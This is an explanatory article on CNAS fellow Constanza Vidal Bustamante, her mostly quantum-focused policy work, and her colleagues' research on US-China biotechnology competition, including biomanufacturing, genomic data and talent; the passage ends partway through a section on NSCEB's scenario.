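# Constanza Vidal Bustamante and US-China biotechnology competition

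## What Vidal Bustamante has published and said

Constanza M. Vidal Bustamante is a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on national security policy, where she leads research on quantum and space technology. Quantum technologies are devices, such as quantum computers and very sensitive sensors, that use the behavior of matter and light at the smallest scales. The United States and China compete in both fields, as well as in biotechnology. CNAS has published a good deal on the biotechnology competition, but she did not write or co-write any of its main publications on the subject. Her writing deals mostly with quantum technology, semiconductors and American technology policy at large, and mentions biotechnology only in passing.

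Biotechnology is the engineering of living systems to make medicines, crops, materials and other products. Biomanufacturing is the use of cells or other biological systems to make products at industrial scale, such as growing engineered bacteria to produce insulin. Genomics is the reading and analysis of organisms' complete genetic material.

Much of the current interest in biotechnology comes from the falling price of genomics. Vivek Chilukuri and Hannah Kelley write in CNAS's *Biopower* (2025) that the Human Genome Project spent 13 years and $2.7 billion sequencing the human genome, and that the best machines now do it in less than a day for under $1,000. Cheap sequencing produces large amounts of biological data, which researchers can search with machine learning for new drugs or materials. The results have military uses as well as medical and agricultural ones, so officials in Washington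 have come to treat biotechnology as a security matter.

### Training and career

Vidal Bustamante holds bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees from Harvard, all in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. For her doctorate she used wearable sensors to track people's behavior and health over long periods. That work gave her experience with human health data, which the United States and China compete over. It is not closely related to genetics, gene editing or drug manufacturing, and nothing in her published record suggests that she claims expertise in those fields.

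She began working on policy while she was still a student. She was president of the Harvard Science Policy Group and did research at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, part of Harvard's school of government. In 2024 she held a fellowship at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on scientific questions. There she led a project on the workforce the United States would need to manufacture semiconductors, and helped with workshops on topics including moving inventions from the laboratory to the market and technological innovation in health care.

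Three short biographies differ slightly on her connection with biotechnology. In *About me*, a page on her personal website from her time at the National Academies, she wrote that she was investigating "foundational and emerging technologies (semiconductors, AI, biotech)" for the Belfer Center. The think tank CNAS says in her staff profile, *Constanza M. Vidal Bustamante*, that she leads its quantum policy work and "contributes to biotechnology policy work." Her biography at Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, is also titled *Constanza M. Vidal Bustamante*. It lists her portfolios as quantum and space technology and does not mention biotechnology.

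The CNAS profile and the Just Security biography are both undated. The CNAS profile is probably older, because it lists work from October 2024 as recent and does not mention space. If so, biotechnology was a secondary part of her job in her first months at CNAS, and she later stopped working on it or did too little to mention. CNAS does not explain in the profile what she contributed. She may have helped colleagues finish *Biopower*, which came out in January 2025, but that is a guess based on the timing, and helping with the report would not mean she wrote it. The profile is at most evidence that she was assigned to work on biotechnology, and it contains no indication of her opinions.

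### Reports, papers and talks

Her early publications came out of the Belfer Center. In *Technology Primer*, Vidal Bustamante, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues (2022) explained how social media platforms choose what to recommend to users and how governments might regulate those choices. That subject is unrelated to biotechnology.

*Unraveling the Political Dynamics Shaping the U.S. Strategy for Technology Leadership*, a working paper Vidal Bustamante wrote with Douglass Vijay Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, comes closer. It examines how Congress came to pass the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes semiconductor factories and supports research. They published it on February 20, 2024, while Vidal Bustamante was still a doctoral candidate.

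The word "biotechnology" appears once in the body of the paper, in a list of research areas for which the law authorized federal money, alongside semiconductor materials, quantum computing and artificial intelligence. An authorization permits a later Congress to spend the money, and the authors point out that this part of the law came without direct appropriations. A reader can learn from the mention that Congress considered biotechnology strategic, but not how the authors would rank it against the other fields or how they thought China was doing in it.

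Vidal Bustamante and Calidas mention medicines in two other places. They describe President Biden's 2021 order on supply chains, which made drugs and their active ingredients one of four product groups for urgent review, along with semiconductors, large batteries and critical minerals. They also describe Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that guaranteed purchases of COVID-19 vaccines before companies had finished making them. They call the program "successful" and cite it as an example of how a government can lower risk for manufacturers. This is about as close as the paper comes to judging biotechnology policy, and it appears in a list of financing methods taken from an article by David Adler and William Bonvillian.

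On April 24, 2024, she and Calidas moderated a Belfer Center panel on the politics behind the same law and the options for later legislation. Moderators generally ask questions more than they state their own views.

Since joining CNAS, Vidal Bustamante has focused mostly on quantum technology. CNAS credits her with the report *Atomic Advantage*, on quantum sensing, which uses atoms to measure time, motion or magnetic fields with great precision. She also discussed quantum policy on an industry podcast, which CNAS summarized in *Constanza Bustamante, Research Fellow at the Center for a New American Security* (September 29, 2025). Part of the conversation covered how China and the United States differ in developing technology. This is the fullest account of the rivalry attributed to her, and it was about quantum technology. In a talk that CNAS (2025) announced on October 17, she discussed technology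 sovereignty, the attempt by governments to rely on their own suppliers for important technologies.

### Her comments on the 2024 AI memorandum

Vidal Bustamante's most direct reference to biotechnology under her own name is in a document about artificial intelligence, CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024). *Noteworthy* reprints large parts of President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, with remarks by twelve CNAS researchers between the passages. CNAS published it the day after the memorandum or soon after that. The twelve researchers share authorship of the document, but each remark is signed by one person, and Vidal Bustamante signed six.

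Most of her six remarks concern people. She called it a bold step for the administration to declare skilled immigration a national security priority during an election season, and she warned that favoring foreign workers too heavily over domestic ones would draw opposition from both parties. She asked whether semiconductor jobs that need no advanced degree would go to Americans. She also asked what the memorandum meant by "appropriate vetting" of foreign experts, including whether officials would look at ties to particular countries and whether students would face the same checks as company employees. She recommended that a planned study of the AI labor market cover other technologies, since many draw on the same skills. Finally, she thought that lessons from the government's purchasing of AI might carry over to other fields where the leading suppliers are not traditional defense contractors.

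Vidal Bustamante mentioned biotechnology in a remark about visas. The memorandum told agencies to look for ways to speed up applications from people who work with "sensitive technologies." She wrote that it did not define the term, which, based on the administration's earlier statements, "could include quantum, biotech, and clean energy technologies." She saw a chance for one plan to cut waiting times across all the strategic fields, but expected difficulties over which technologies and jobs would qualify and over applicants with ties to countries of concern.

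She was working out what an undefined phrase might cover, and biotechnology was one of three examples. It is reasonable to conclude that she thought biotechnology researchers might benefit from faster visas, but this doesn't show how she thinks the United States compares with China in the field.

Sam Howell, a CNAS colleague of Vidal Bustamante who also works on quantum technology, makes a stronger statement about biotechnology in the same document. Howell wrote that AI, quantum and biotechnology could widen global social and economic divides, violate people's privacy and security, and displace workers. Howell added that the first country to develop and deploy such tools would have an advantage in deciding whether they serve democratic values. Anyone who cites the commentary by its list of authors, without checking the name under the paragraph, could easily attribute this to Vidal Bustamante.

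### The panel of November 2025

On November 13, 2025, CNAS posted a notice that she had joined an expert panel on US-China competition in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors and quantum computing. The notice, *U.S.-China Technology Competition* (2025), is one sentence followed by a referral to the American Leadership Initiative, a US policy organization, for "the full interview." CNAS misspelled her surname as "Bustamente," so a search for the correct spelling may miss the event.

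Of her public appearances, this panel is the most directly tied to US-China biotechnology competition, since the subject is in its title. But the CNAS notice lists only the panel's subjects, not her remarks, the other speakers, or who covered which technology. The panel covered four fields, so Vidal Bustamante, a quantum specialist, may well have left biotechnology to someone else. She may also have compared quantum technology and biotechnology, given her earlier interest in both. The notice is not enough evidence to attribute any argument about China's biotechnology industry to her.

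### Who wrote the CNAS work on biotechnology

A think tank report represents the views of the people who put their names to it. Their colleagues may agree with it, disagree or never have read it. The Belfer Center noted at the front of Vidal Bustamante's 2024 working paper that the views were "solely those of the author(s)" and that Harvard did not endorse them. Likewise, she does not vouch for a colleague's report by working at the same institution.

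Chilukuri and Kelley wrote *Biopower*, the longest CNAS study of the subject (CNAS, 2025). Chilukuri directs the CNAS Technology and National Security Program, where Vidal Bustamante works, so the two are certainly in contact. They may well agree on much, but she has not said so. Kelley had been a research associate in the same program and went on to advise the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to recommend policy in this area.

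"AI-Ready Biodata Is America's Next Strategic Infrastructure," an article about biological data such as genetic sequences and health records, first appeared in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine on defense and foreign policy. CNAS credits it to Howell alone on its page for the November panel, but to Michelle Holko and Howell on its page for the January 2025 policy brief *Make America the Biopower*. The joint credit is more likely to be right, because it is easier to leave out a co-author by mistake than to add one. Holko had also written for CNAS on biological data in April 2024.

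In related pieces, Carol Kuntz examined the problems of American life science databases, and Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers studied how AI might change the danger from biological weapons.

CNAS also has a Task Force on Biotechnology and American Competitiveness. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, chairs it, and Chilukuri is its executive director. CNAS lists 22 other members, and Vidal Bustamante is not among them. Several members work for companies with a commercial stake in the policies under discussion, including the gene-sequencing firm Illumina and Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers cells for other businesses.

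On June 3, 2025, CNAS held a conference session on US-China competition in biotechnology, titled *The Battle for Biopower*, with Chilukuri and Caitlin Frazer, the executive director of the NSCEB.

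## How she explains US-China technology competition

Vidal Bustamante's 2024 paper on the rivalry was about what the two US political parties will and won't pay for to stay ahead of China. Since 2025 she has written mostly about the quantum industry.

### Where the parties agree and disagree

In their Belfer Center paper, Vidal Bustamante and Calidas use the CHIPS and Science Act as a case study. The semiconductor half of the law provided $52 billion. The science half authorized research money and created a directorate at the National Science Foundation, a federal funder of basic research, to help turn discoveries into products.

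They argue that national security unites the coalition. Members of both parties said competition with China was their main reason for the spending. Supporters often pointed out that the US share of world semiconductor manufacturing had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2022. Jobs also mattered to the 24 House Republicans who voted for the bill, mostly from states such as Ohio and Texas where voters expected new factories.

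The parties, and factions within them, disagreed about what the law was for. House Democrats wanted research aimed at problems like climate change and inequality, while the original Senate bill listed technologies important for competing with other powers. Congressional staff told the authors that this dispute nearly killed the science half of the law. After the law passed, Senator John Cornyn, who had introduced the original semiconductor bill, objected when the Biden administration considered social goals in awarding the subsidies.

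They also disagreed about method. Vidal Bustamante and Calidas call policies that keep technology away from rivals "defensive" and policies that build up capacity at home "offensive." By their account, the first Trump administration relied on tariffs and restrictions, and President Biden kept the restrictions and added large subsidies. Another dispute was over which stages of a technology's development the government should fund. Since the Second World War, it has mostly funded only early research in civilian fields, while in defense it has funded every stage and often bought the first products. Some supporters of the 2022 law saw it as a rare exception, and others wanted more laws like it.

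This is a persuasive account of one law, but semiconductors had a political advantage that many technologies lack, because subsidizing them produces a large factory in some legislator's state. The paper briefly mentions biotechnology and medicines, but its argument doesn't rely on them.

### State-led and science-first

Vidal Bustamante contrasted the two countries' models on a quantum technology podcast in September 2025. In its summary, CNAS describes the Chinese model as "state-led, scale-oriented" and the American one as "science-first," with private companies turning research into products. The labels may be CNAS's wording rather than hers. She described the same differences at much greater length the following year in a report and an interview, again about quantum technology.

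In *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026), Vidal Bustamante and John Burke, a physicist who formerly directed quantum science at the Defense Department, begin with funding. US federal spending on quantum research has grown about fivefold since 2018, to roughly $1 billion a year. Of the $5.08 billion spent in fiscal years 2019 to 2024, $1.42 billion went to fundamental science, $1.36 billion to computing, $1.20 billion to sensing and $0.51 billion to networking. The remaining $0.61 billion, or 12 percent, went to "quantum technology," a category that includes the lasers, refrigerators, materials and manufacturing methods that quantum machines depend on. Because the category also covers unrelated work, such as studies of cybersecurity risk, they put the true share for these enabling technologies below 12 percent.

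That figure counts spending by its label. Some of the money labeled for computers and sensors also reaches suppliers through subcontracts, though the authors argue that too little does. They give no matching breakdown for China, so the figure is good evidence of an American gap but doesn't show how China divides its budget.

China's planners set specific research targets as well as broad priorities. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 lists quantum technology first among the "future industries." In 2025 the industry ministry announced 17 quantum tasks with a 2026 deadline, including control systems for computers with more than 1,000 qubits, the basic units of quantum information. Vidal Bustamante takes such contests seriously, as she explained in *The Quantum Industrial Base*, an April 2026 interview with ChinaTalk. She said the targets usually copy the best Western machine and the deadlines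 look absurd, but governments at several levels hold the contests so often that somebody eventually succeeds. "Maybe you get a thousand submissions of which 999 are bad," she said. American agencies run fewer programs, and their officials know the science well enough to design them carefully. She considers this an advantage over both China and Europe, and worries a little that it is eroding.

The contrast is weakest among companies. The United States has the densest concentration of quantum firms of any country, and they do most of the work of commercializing research. But Vidal Bustamante told ChinaTalk that China now has many private quantum start-ups too, often led by prominent academics, and she warned against dismissing them as extensions of the state. China's model is state-led in that the government picks the goals and provides much of the early demand, but that doesn't mean it runs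 the firms.

The report focuses on supply chains. Few customers buy quantum machines, so investors have little reason to pay for factories that make the specialized parts. The parts stay expensive and slow to arrive, which keeps customers away. Vixar, a Minnesota company, was once the only domestic commercial supplier of a tiny laser used in quantum clocks and sensors. The world market for the laser was about 50,000 units a year. After the electronics firm ams OSRAM bought Vixar in 2018, Vixar dropped the laser to make smartphone parts, which sell in the hundreds of millions.

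Vidal Bustamante and Burke contrast this with PreciLasers, a Shanghai company that started in 2017 and became a leading supplier of quantum-grade lasers. It grew out of a team at the state-funded Chinese Academy of Sciences and holds official designations that can bring state support. US quantum executives attribute its rise to subsidies, preferential purchasing and possibly reverse engineering. Those executives know the market, but some may compete with PreciLasers or with firms it supplies. ChinaTalk states in its episode notes that a Chinese supplier "reverse-engineered" a Danish product. In the interview, Vidal Bustamante said only that people in the industry were discussing whether it had.

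The last step is production at scale. China pairs its research spending with strong manufacturing, which the authors expect will help it build and deploy quantum systems quickly. They think the United States still has time because the parts for very large quantum computers mostly don't exist yet. Vidal Bustamante told ChinaTalk that "nobody has control over a supply chain that doesn't yet exist." Today's best dilution refrigerators, which cool some kinds of quantum chip to a tiny fraction of a degree above absolute zero, hold about 1,000 qubits. A useful machine may need a million, and adding refrigerators won't be enough because the wiring brings in heat.

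Vidal Bustamante and Burke judge that China leads in quantum communications and has nearly reached parity with the United States in computing and sensing. In the interview, Vidal Bustamante said that China's newer computing start-ups were probably not very close to matching American capabilities. Both can be true if China's best machines are much better than those of its newest companies. Quantum communications may also matter more than many Western experts have assumed. In *The Entanglement Edge* (May 2026), Vidal Bustamante and Peirce call quantum networking "underappreciated" in the competition between the two countries.

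The authors conclude that markets alone can't yet support the suppliers the industry needs, so government should pay for component research, test facilities and early purchases. Their evidence comes from more than 30 interviews, a private roundtable and published documents. Many of the people they consulted work in the industry that would receive the money. Burke himself is chief product officer of Beacon Photonics, a start-up in one of the fields they want to fund, as the report discloses. These interests don't make the diagnosis wrong, and the Vixar case and the federal budget figures don't depend on anyone's opinion, but claims about how much subsidy is necessary deserve more caution.

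Their sense of urgency also depends on their expectation that quantum sensors and computers will begin moving into practical use within three to five years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, warns in *U.S. Quantum Leadership* that commercial applications "may be decades away." The shorter forecast is more believable for sensors, which are already in field trials, than for large computers.

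### Tariffs, export controls and research security

Vidal Bustamante opposes broad tariffs on quantum components. In a 2025 Washington Examiner article, *Don’t Let Tariffs Ruin America’s Quantum Leadership*, she argued that the 10 percent baseline tariff and higher rates on some countries were causing severe costs and delays of several months for a young industry that buys parts from Europe, China and Japan. Vidal Bustamante and Burke add that some components cost millions of dollars each, so even a modest tariff can cost as much as an engineer's annual salary. Often there is no American supplier.

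She supports some trade barriers. The United States exempts some goods imported for research from its tariffs, and American laboratories use the exemption to buy Chinese lasers at little or no extra cost. In March 2026 she and Burke recommended reassessing the exemption. A month later she told ChinaTalk that the lasers should not keep entering the US market, and admitted that the quantum industry would not like the idea. She argued that the United States has capable laser makers, that the same lasers have defense uses, and that the Chinese product may have benefited from subsidies and improperly obtained designs. She would not ban every simple part inside a machine, though she said she had no clear line between what to ban and what to allow.

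Such bans make research more expensive. Zachary Yerushalmi, one of the interviewers, said that Chinese wiring assemblies for refrigerators cost a tenth of the American price, so a laboratory barred from buying them could run far fewer experiments. Vidal Bustamante proposes supporting domestic suppliers at the same time, which is reasonable for a few important components but would be very expensive for all of them.

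She is skeptical of some export controls, which restrict what American firms may sell abroad. The United States and its partners imposed controls on quantum equipment, including dilution refrigerators, between 2020 and early 2024. Several Chinese manufacturers then appeared, and she told ChinaTalk that the policy "seems to have backfired." She added that China was still not making the refrigerators in large numbers. The timing fits her explanation but doesn't prove it. State-affiliated media reported mass production of one Chinese model in 2024, and a machine that difficult to build was probably in development before the last controls took effect.

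Research security means protecting research from theft and foreign interference. Her CNAS staff profile says she wants to rethink the existing rules with researchers, industry and other countries. She and Burke recommend stronger protection of data and intellectual property, with controls limited to the highest risks so that trusted partners can keep working together. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, says China closes off its quantum sector less on security grounds than the United States or Britain does and officially encourages foreign involvement, but it warns that China still aims to dominate key fields. American rules that are too broad could therefore cut off useful exchanges that China still permits.

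She worries about relations with allies for similar reasons. The European Union restricts some public quantum money to European firms, whereas eight of the 18 companies in the largest US quantum program are foreign. In an article for Just Security, *Quantum Computing's Industrial Challenge* (2026), she warned both sides against turning self-reliance into "costly fragmentation." Quantum suppliers already have too few customers, and they would have even fewer if allies shut each other out.

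### Would the contrast hold for biotechnology?

Vidal Bustamante has published no argument that her contrast applies to biotechnology, so testing it there means relying on other people's evidence.

In the transcript of the ChinaTalk episode, it is Yerushalmi who compares quantum technology to biotechnology. Listeners could easily attribute the comparison to Vidal Bustamante because the episode notes list "Why quantum looks more like biotech than semiconductors" as a topic. She had just contrasted the roughly 90 companies building quantum hardware with the semiconductor industry, and she did not mention biotechnology. Yerushalmi then said that researchers attack cancer with several kinds of treatment at once, much as quantum companies pursue several kinds of machine. His comparison is fair with respect to technical variety, but it does not address who buys the products.

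The idea that China's government sets priorities and supports them for decades is well supported in biotechnology. According to Security Nexus' *Deterrence of Biotechnological Threats* (2026), published by a US defense institute, China created a national center for biotechnology development in 1983. Michelle Rozo (2024) told a congressional commission that China had supported the industry for two decades through research spending, talent recruitment, state-backed companies, and legal and illegal acquisition of foreign technology. These accounts show that China made the effort, but it is harder to show that the effort caused the industry's success, since skilled scientists and private investors could have produced some of it anyway.

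The argument about missing customers does not apply to medicines. Vidal Bustamante and Burke cite a projected world market for quantum computing and sensing of about $3 billion in 2027. S&P Global (2026) found that 53 percent of business technology leaders expressed high intent to invest in quantum computing, up from 46 percent a year earlier, but that intent may not lead to sales. Drug companies, by contrast, already sell to hospitals, insurers and governments, so a firm with an effective new medicine seldom needs the state to be its first customer. Investors will pay for years of research because they can estimate what a successful drug would earn.

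This also changes how the American model should be judged. In quantum technology, the handover from public research to private firms breaks down partly because suppliers can't sell enough, a problem the drug industry mostly doesn't have. CNBC reported layoffs and empty laboratories around Boston in 2025, which may reflect some other weakness or only a bad period for investment. Anyone who claims that the science-first model is failing in biotechnology would need to show that good American projects are being abandoned for lack of support.

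Other biotechnology products may be closer to the quantum case. ChinaTalk's *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit* criticizes the use of "biotech" without separating medicines from agriculture or research from regulation. A company that grows a new industrial material in engineered cells might well struggle to find early buyers and affordable factory space. Government purchases could then help for the same reasons as in quantum technology, but the evidence has to come from that market.

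Scale also means something different for medicines, because a drug maker can't start selling once customers are satisfied that its product works, as a laser maker can. It must first test the drug on patients in clinical trials and persuade a regulator that it is safe and effective. Cynthia Tong, a co-author of a Harvard report on the competition, told CNBC that China has more flexible regulation and that the American approval process tends to take longer. If she is right, some of China's speed comes from its regulators, who have no real counterpart in the quantum contrast. Useful evidence would be how long trials take and what they cost in each country, and whether American regulators accept the Chinese results.

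Licensing is an even bigger difference. PreciLasers takes sales from American laser makers, whereas a Chinese company that discovers a drug can sell an American company the right to develop and market it. Both firms can then profit, and American patients may get a better treatment. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, notes that China's biotechnology sector has formed commercial partnerships around the world, particularly in pharmaceuticals. Commentators quoted in CEPA's *The West Must Confront China’s Biotech Offensive* see little reason for patients to care where a medicine was invented. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, replies that drug companies can't tell whether a Chinese partner has military ties or must share its data with the state. That is a serious objection to particular deals, but it doesn't show that licensing weakens the American industry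 overall, which depends on where the profits, skills and later discoveries end up.

Vidal Bustamante's views on trade controls apply only partly to biotechnology. She told ChinaTalk that the effect of export controls depends on the specific input, which should be as true of laboratory equipment as of refrigerators. Her view is harder to apply to biological data. NSCEB (2026) recommends blocking China from obtaining sensitive American data, but a copied database, unlike a refrigerator, never needs replacement parts. Controls on data might therefore fail more completely after a single leak, though they would be less likely to create a rival manufacturer. Her case against broad tariffs depends on American buyers having no other suppliers, so it would have to be checked product by product for drug ingredients and laboratory supplies.

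## What her CNAS colleagues claim about biotechnology

Vivek Chilukuri and Hannah Kelley use "biopower" to mean a country's capacity to strengthen its national and economic security with emerging biotechnologies. The CNAS announcement of their January 2025 report, *Biopower*, presents the concept as new. They apply the term to energy, farming and defense as well as medicine. This breadth makes countries hard to rank, since a country can be strong in cancer drugs and weak in vitamins.

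### The argument of *Biopower*

Chilukuri and Kelley think the United States leads the world in biotechnology but could lose its place to China. In the CNAS report, they attribute the American lead to research institutes, private investment, skilled people, and allies. The weaknesses they list are too few factories, confusing regulation, poorly organized data, and investors who put most of their money into medicine.

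Vidal Bustamante's CNAS colleagues want the United States to stay ahead in biotechnology partly to protect its people from pandemics and biological weapons. They also expect that lead to bring new military materials, such as concrete containing bacteria that fill cracks, as well as economic growth, cleaner fuels and more influence over the field's ethical rules. They concede that the country can't realistically beat China in every sector.

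Their economic case relies on very large forecasts. They cite the consulting firm McKinsey for a direct impact of up to $4 trillion a year, which they place between 2030 and 2040 in one passage and over the next 20 years in another. They also use a related forecast that biological processes could supply 60 percent of the physical inputs to the world economy. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *A Competitive Analysis of the Biomanufacturing Strategic Landscape and Technology Stack*, Fluegel (2026) warns that such assumptions may be optimistic.

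Chilukuri and Kelley attribute China's rise to public money, steady political support, a huge home market, foreign capital, and biological data collected legally and illegally. They cite estimates that all levels of Chinese government have invested up to $100 billion in life sciences research. *Lab Leader, Market Ascender* (Brown and Groenewegen-Lau, 2025), a study for the German research institute MERICS that was updated in February 2026, reports at least 20 billion yuan (2.6 billion euros) of public research funding in 2023. At that rate, investing $100 billion would take more than 30 years, but the 2023 figure excludes large, undisclosed sums for national "megaprojects" and most local subsidies. In August 2024, Shanghai alone pledged $4 billion for companies running clinical trials there.

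Brown and Groenewegen-Lau trace the policy behind this funding from a 2006 plan that started research programs on modified crops, drugs and vaccines, through drug approval reforms in 2015 and 2017, to the first five-year plan for the whole bioeconomy in 2022. The plans were mostly about research at first, but later ones were meant to turn the results into products.

The NSCEB, the congressional biotechnology commission, considers China's government the more active of the two. Its June 2026 comparison, *U.S. vs. China*, notes that the United States still has no national biotechnology strategy, only bills to create one. It also points to China's government guidance funds, which mix public and private capital. At their peak in 2021, about 1,800 funds had combined fundraising targets of more than $1.5 trillion. But that total is the amount sought, not the amount raised, and the funds cover many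 industries. ChinaTalk also describes wasteful use of capital and poor coordination between Chinese agencies. The NSCEB comparison is good evidence of which government has followed the commission's advice, but weaker evidence of results.

Chilukuri and Kelley recommend at least $20 billion in new federal funding, much of it for uses outside medicine, where private investors are scarcer. They would make it easier for foreign scientists to immigrate while tightening research security, and create one federal office where companies could take their regulatory questions. They also propose an American Biobank modeled on the UK Biobank, which holds the full genetic sequences of 500,000 people. The NSCEB asked for a similar sum in its April 2025 report, at least $15 billion over five years, according to CNBC.

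Whether China is about to overtake the United States depends on what one counts. Brown and Groenewegen-Lau's figures put different countries first:

| Measure | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top academic talent, 2019–2023 | 30% | 27% | 12% |
| International biotechnology patents, 2023 | 1,918 | 3,721 | 1,369 |
| Share of world biotechnology market, 2024 | 4.8% | 35% | 31% |

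China does best in research. Chilukuri and Kelley say it produces more than three times as much high-impact work as the United States in synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems. Brown and Groenewegen-Lau credit China with 61 percent of the most-cited papers in that field in 2023. Citations show which research other scientists use, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone can make or sell the result. Brown and Groenewegen-Lau say China's research lead has so far done little for its industry.

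International patents track commercial activity more closely, because a company usually seeks protection abroad only for something it hopes to sell there, but counting them treats trivial and valuable patents alike. Market share probably understates China's ability, because it depends on prices and the Chinese government keeps drug prices low.

### Biological data as infrastructure

Sam Howell's main argument about biotechnology is that a shortage of good data now limits what AI can do in biology more than a shortage of computers, money or talent (Holko, Wilbanks and Howell, 2026, *AI-Ready Biodata Is America’s Next Strategic Infrastructure*). A machine-learning model finds patterns across many examples, but it can't combine them reliably if laboratories record their results in different formats or leave out the conditions of an experiment.

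They recommend that the government pay for large datasets designed for AI and make common standards a condition of federal research money. Approved users would send their programs to a secure portal where the data is stored, so nobody would have to hand out copies. Her colleagues put the cost at tens of billions of dollars over a decade.

They argue against leaving data collection to private companies because companies collect data they can profit from soon, which leaves gaps in areas such as farming and defense. They accept that a central collection would attract spies and could help someone design a harmful organism, so they propose audits and several levels of access. They also admit that China's more centralized system has trouble with data quality and that its strict export rules hinder foreign collaboration.

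Their claim that data is the main constraint is harder to accept for now. Fluegel finds that genetic data does not currently limit biomanufacturing in either country, because most producers use a few well-studied organisms. He expects that to change if AI tools become a standard way to design biological parts. The argument for AI-ready biodata therefore depends partly on how quickly that happens.

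The best-known success in the field is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It learned from structures that scientists had worked out over decades. An earlier article on the same theme, Just Security's *America’s Key to Biotechnology Leadership?*, points out that nobody had designed that data for AI. AlphaFold shows how valuable a good collection of data can be, but also that the collection doesn't have to be built for AI.

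### Biomanufacturing

Chilukuri and Kelley call China a biomanufacturing powerhouse, citing its roughly 40 percent share of the world's exports of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make medicines work. That share is a poor measure of biomanufacturing because factories make many of these ingredients by ordinary chemistry, without living cells. It is better evidence that other countries depend on Chinese drug factories.

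Fluegel describes how a manufacturer develops an organism, grows it in a tank called a bioreactor, and then purifies what it makes. Western companies dominate the supply of equipment for making medicines. By one estimate, four American and German firms hold 80 percent of the market for drug-grade bioreactors. The United States and Europe each have about 30 to 40 percent of the capacity for making medicines and food products.

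China leads in cheap bulk products such as amino acids for animal feed. By some estimates, its companies have up to 70 percent of the world's bioreactor capacity. The West still leads in medicines, but a costly cancer drug is made in a small tank that adds far less to total capacity than a huge tank of feed additive. Fluegel cautions that data on bulk production is patchy and that surveys of drug capacity include too few non-Western companies.

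CNAS's June 2025 claim that China already outperforms the United States in biological manufacturing was right about bulk goods but not about advanced medicines. How much this matters depends on whether biological methods become cheap enough to replace older ones. Fluegel expects demand to shift toward bulk materials, which would favor China. Brown and Groenewegen-Lau observe that traditional manufacturing is often still cheaper outside medicine, so China's usual strategy of cutting costs through scale does not yet work well there.

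Chilukuri and Kelley's complaint about American infrastructure is more convincing. Companies need medium-sized plants to test whether a laboratory process will work in a factory. Congress provided $400 million for a network of them in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. By June 2026, according to NSCEB, the program had announced three plants and opened none. China had announced partnerships with 43 companies to build such plants, though these announcements are evidence only of greater ambition, not of greater output.

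### Genomics

Chilukuri and Kelley compare the Chinese gene-sequencing company BGI to Huawei, which became a dominant supplier of 5G equipment with state support. They also warn that Chinese companies are collecting enormous amounts of genetic and health data.

The comparison with Huawei goes too far on current evidence. Fluegel finds that BGI has reached rough parity with Illumina, the American leader, in machines that read DNA in short fragments. Chinese machines cost less, but American and British firms lead in newer machines that read longer stretches. The United States and China both have enough sequencing capacity for their biomanufacturing.

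It is harder to say who has the better data. The China National GeneBank, which BGI helps run, can store 46 petabytes (46 million gigabytes), according to Brown and Groenewegen-Lau, but storage capacity doesn't show how much of the data is accurate or useful. Holko and colleagues cite the Chinese market for prenatal genetic tests, worth about $608 million in 2023, as a sign of how widely hospitals use sequencing. The size of that market is reasonable evidence that the data exists, but not that anyone has used it to make better drugs or AI models.

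Access to genetic data is less balanced. Western countries keep the largest public genetic databases and mostly let researchers anywhere use them, while China tightly controls its own, so Chinese scientists can use both. The United States has started to restrict transfers of genetic data to Chinese organizations, which reduces the imbalance but also gives up some of the openness that made the Western databases valuable.

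### Talent

Chilukuri and Kelley claim that the United States attracts top scientists and engineers more easily than its rivals but still has too few. The claim is about science and engineering in general, so it doesn't show how many biotechnologists the United States or China has.

In the MERICS figures, Chinese institutions employed slightly more of the top academic talent than American ones from 2019 to 2023, which suggests that the US has lost its advantage, at least in universities. The underlying analysis, by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, identifies talent by highly cited papers, so it misses people who run factories, manage clinical trials or do research that companies keep secret. The gap is also only three percentage points, and a different definition of "top" might reverse it.

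Their two recommendations on talent, easier immigration and tighter research security, can conflict. Writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, Simon (2026) argues in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that shutting out Chinese researchers would deprive American laboratories of much of their workforce. Replacing them would require large new investments, and Simon sees little evidence of any. His argument covers science and engineering as a whole, but it should hold for biology laboratories that rely on foreign doctoral students. Security checks aimed at particular risks would do less harm than broad exclusion.

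### Does leadership make a country safer?

Chilukuri and Kelley ask readers to imagine a pandemic in which Americans must wait for Chinese vaccines. Being able to make a vaccine at home or buy one from an ally would protect them in that case, but leading the world in biotechnology doesn't guarantee either. The United States is ahead in much of the drug industry, yet Fluegel reports that it has no domestic production of many vitamins and amino acids that biomanufacturers need.

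Her colleagues could reply that a leading industry gives a country the scientists and companies it needs in an emergency, as it did with COVID-19 vaccines. That is true, and much of the spending they recommend would go to practical capacity, so the objection weakens their emphasis on being first more than their proposals.

Brown and Groenewegen-Lau draw a different lesson from the pandemic, writing that collaborating with China, however difficult, led to better results for patients. But a government short of vaccines will usually serve its own citizens first, so collaboration can't replace production at home.

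The argument about ethical rules is weaker. Chilukuri and Kelley's main example is He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos, which led to the births of two babies in 2018 and a third in 2019. The United States led in biotechnology at the time, and that didn't stop him. They say China's later ethics rules exempted private companies. In 2024 China issued guidelines that prohibit clinical research involving heritable changes to human genes, so China can tighten its rules without the United States extending its lead.

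### Is one side's gain the other's loss?

NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.-China Biotechnology Competition* (2025) opens with a scenario in which Beijing and Shanghai have replaced Boston and San Francisco as the centers of drug research, skilled jobs move abroad, and Chinese patients get the newest treatments first.

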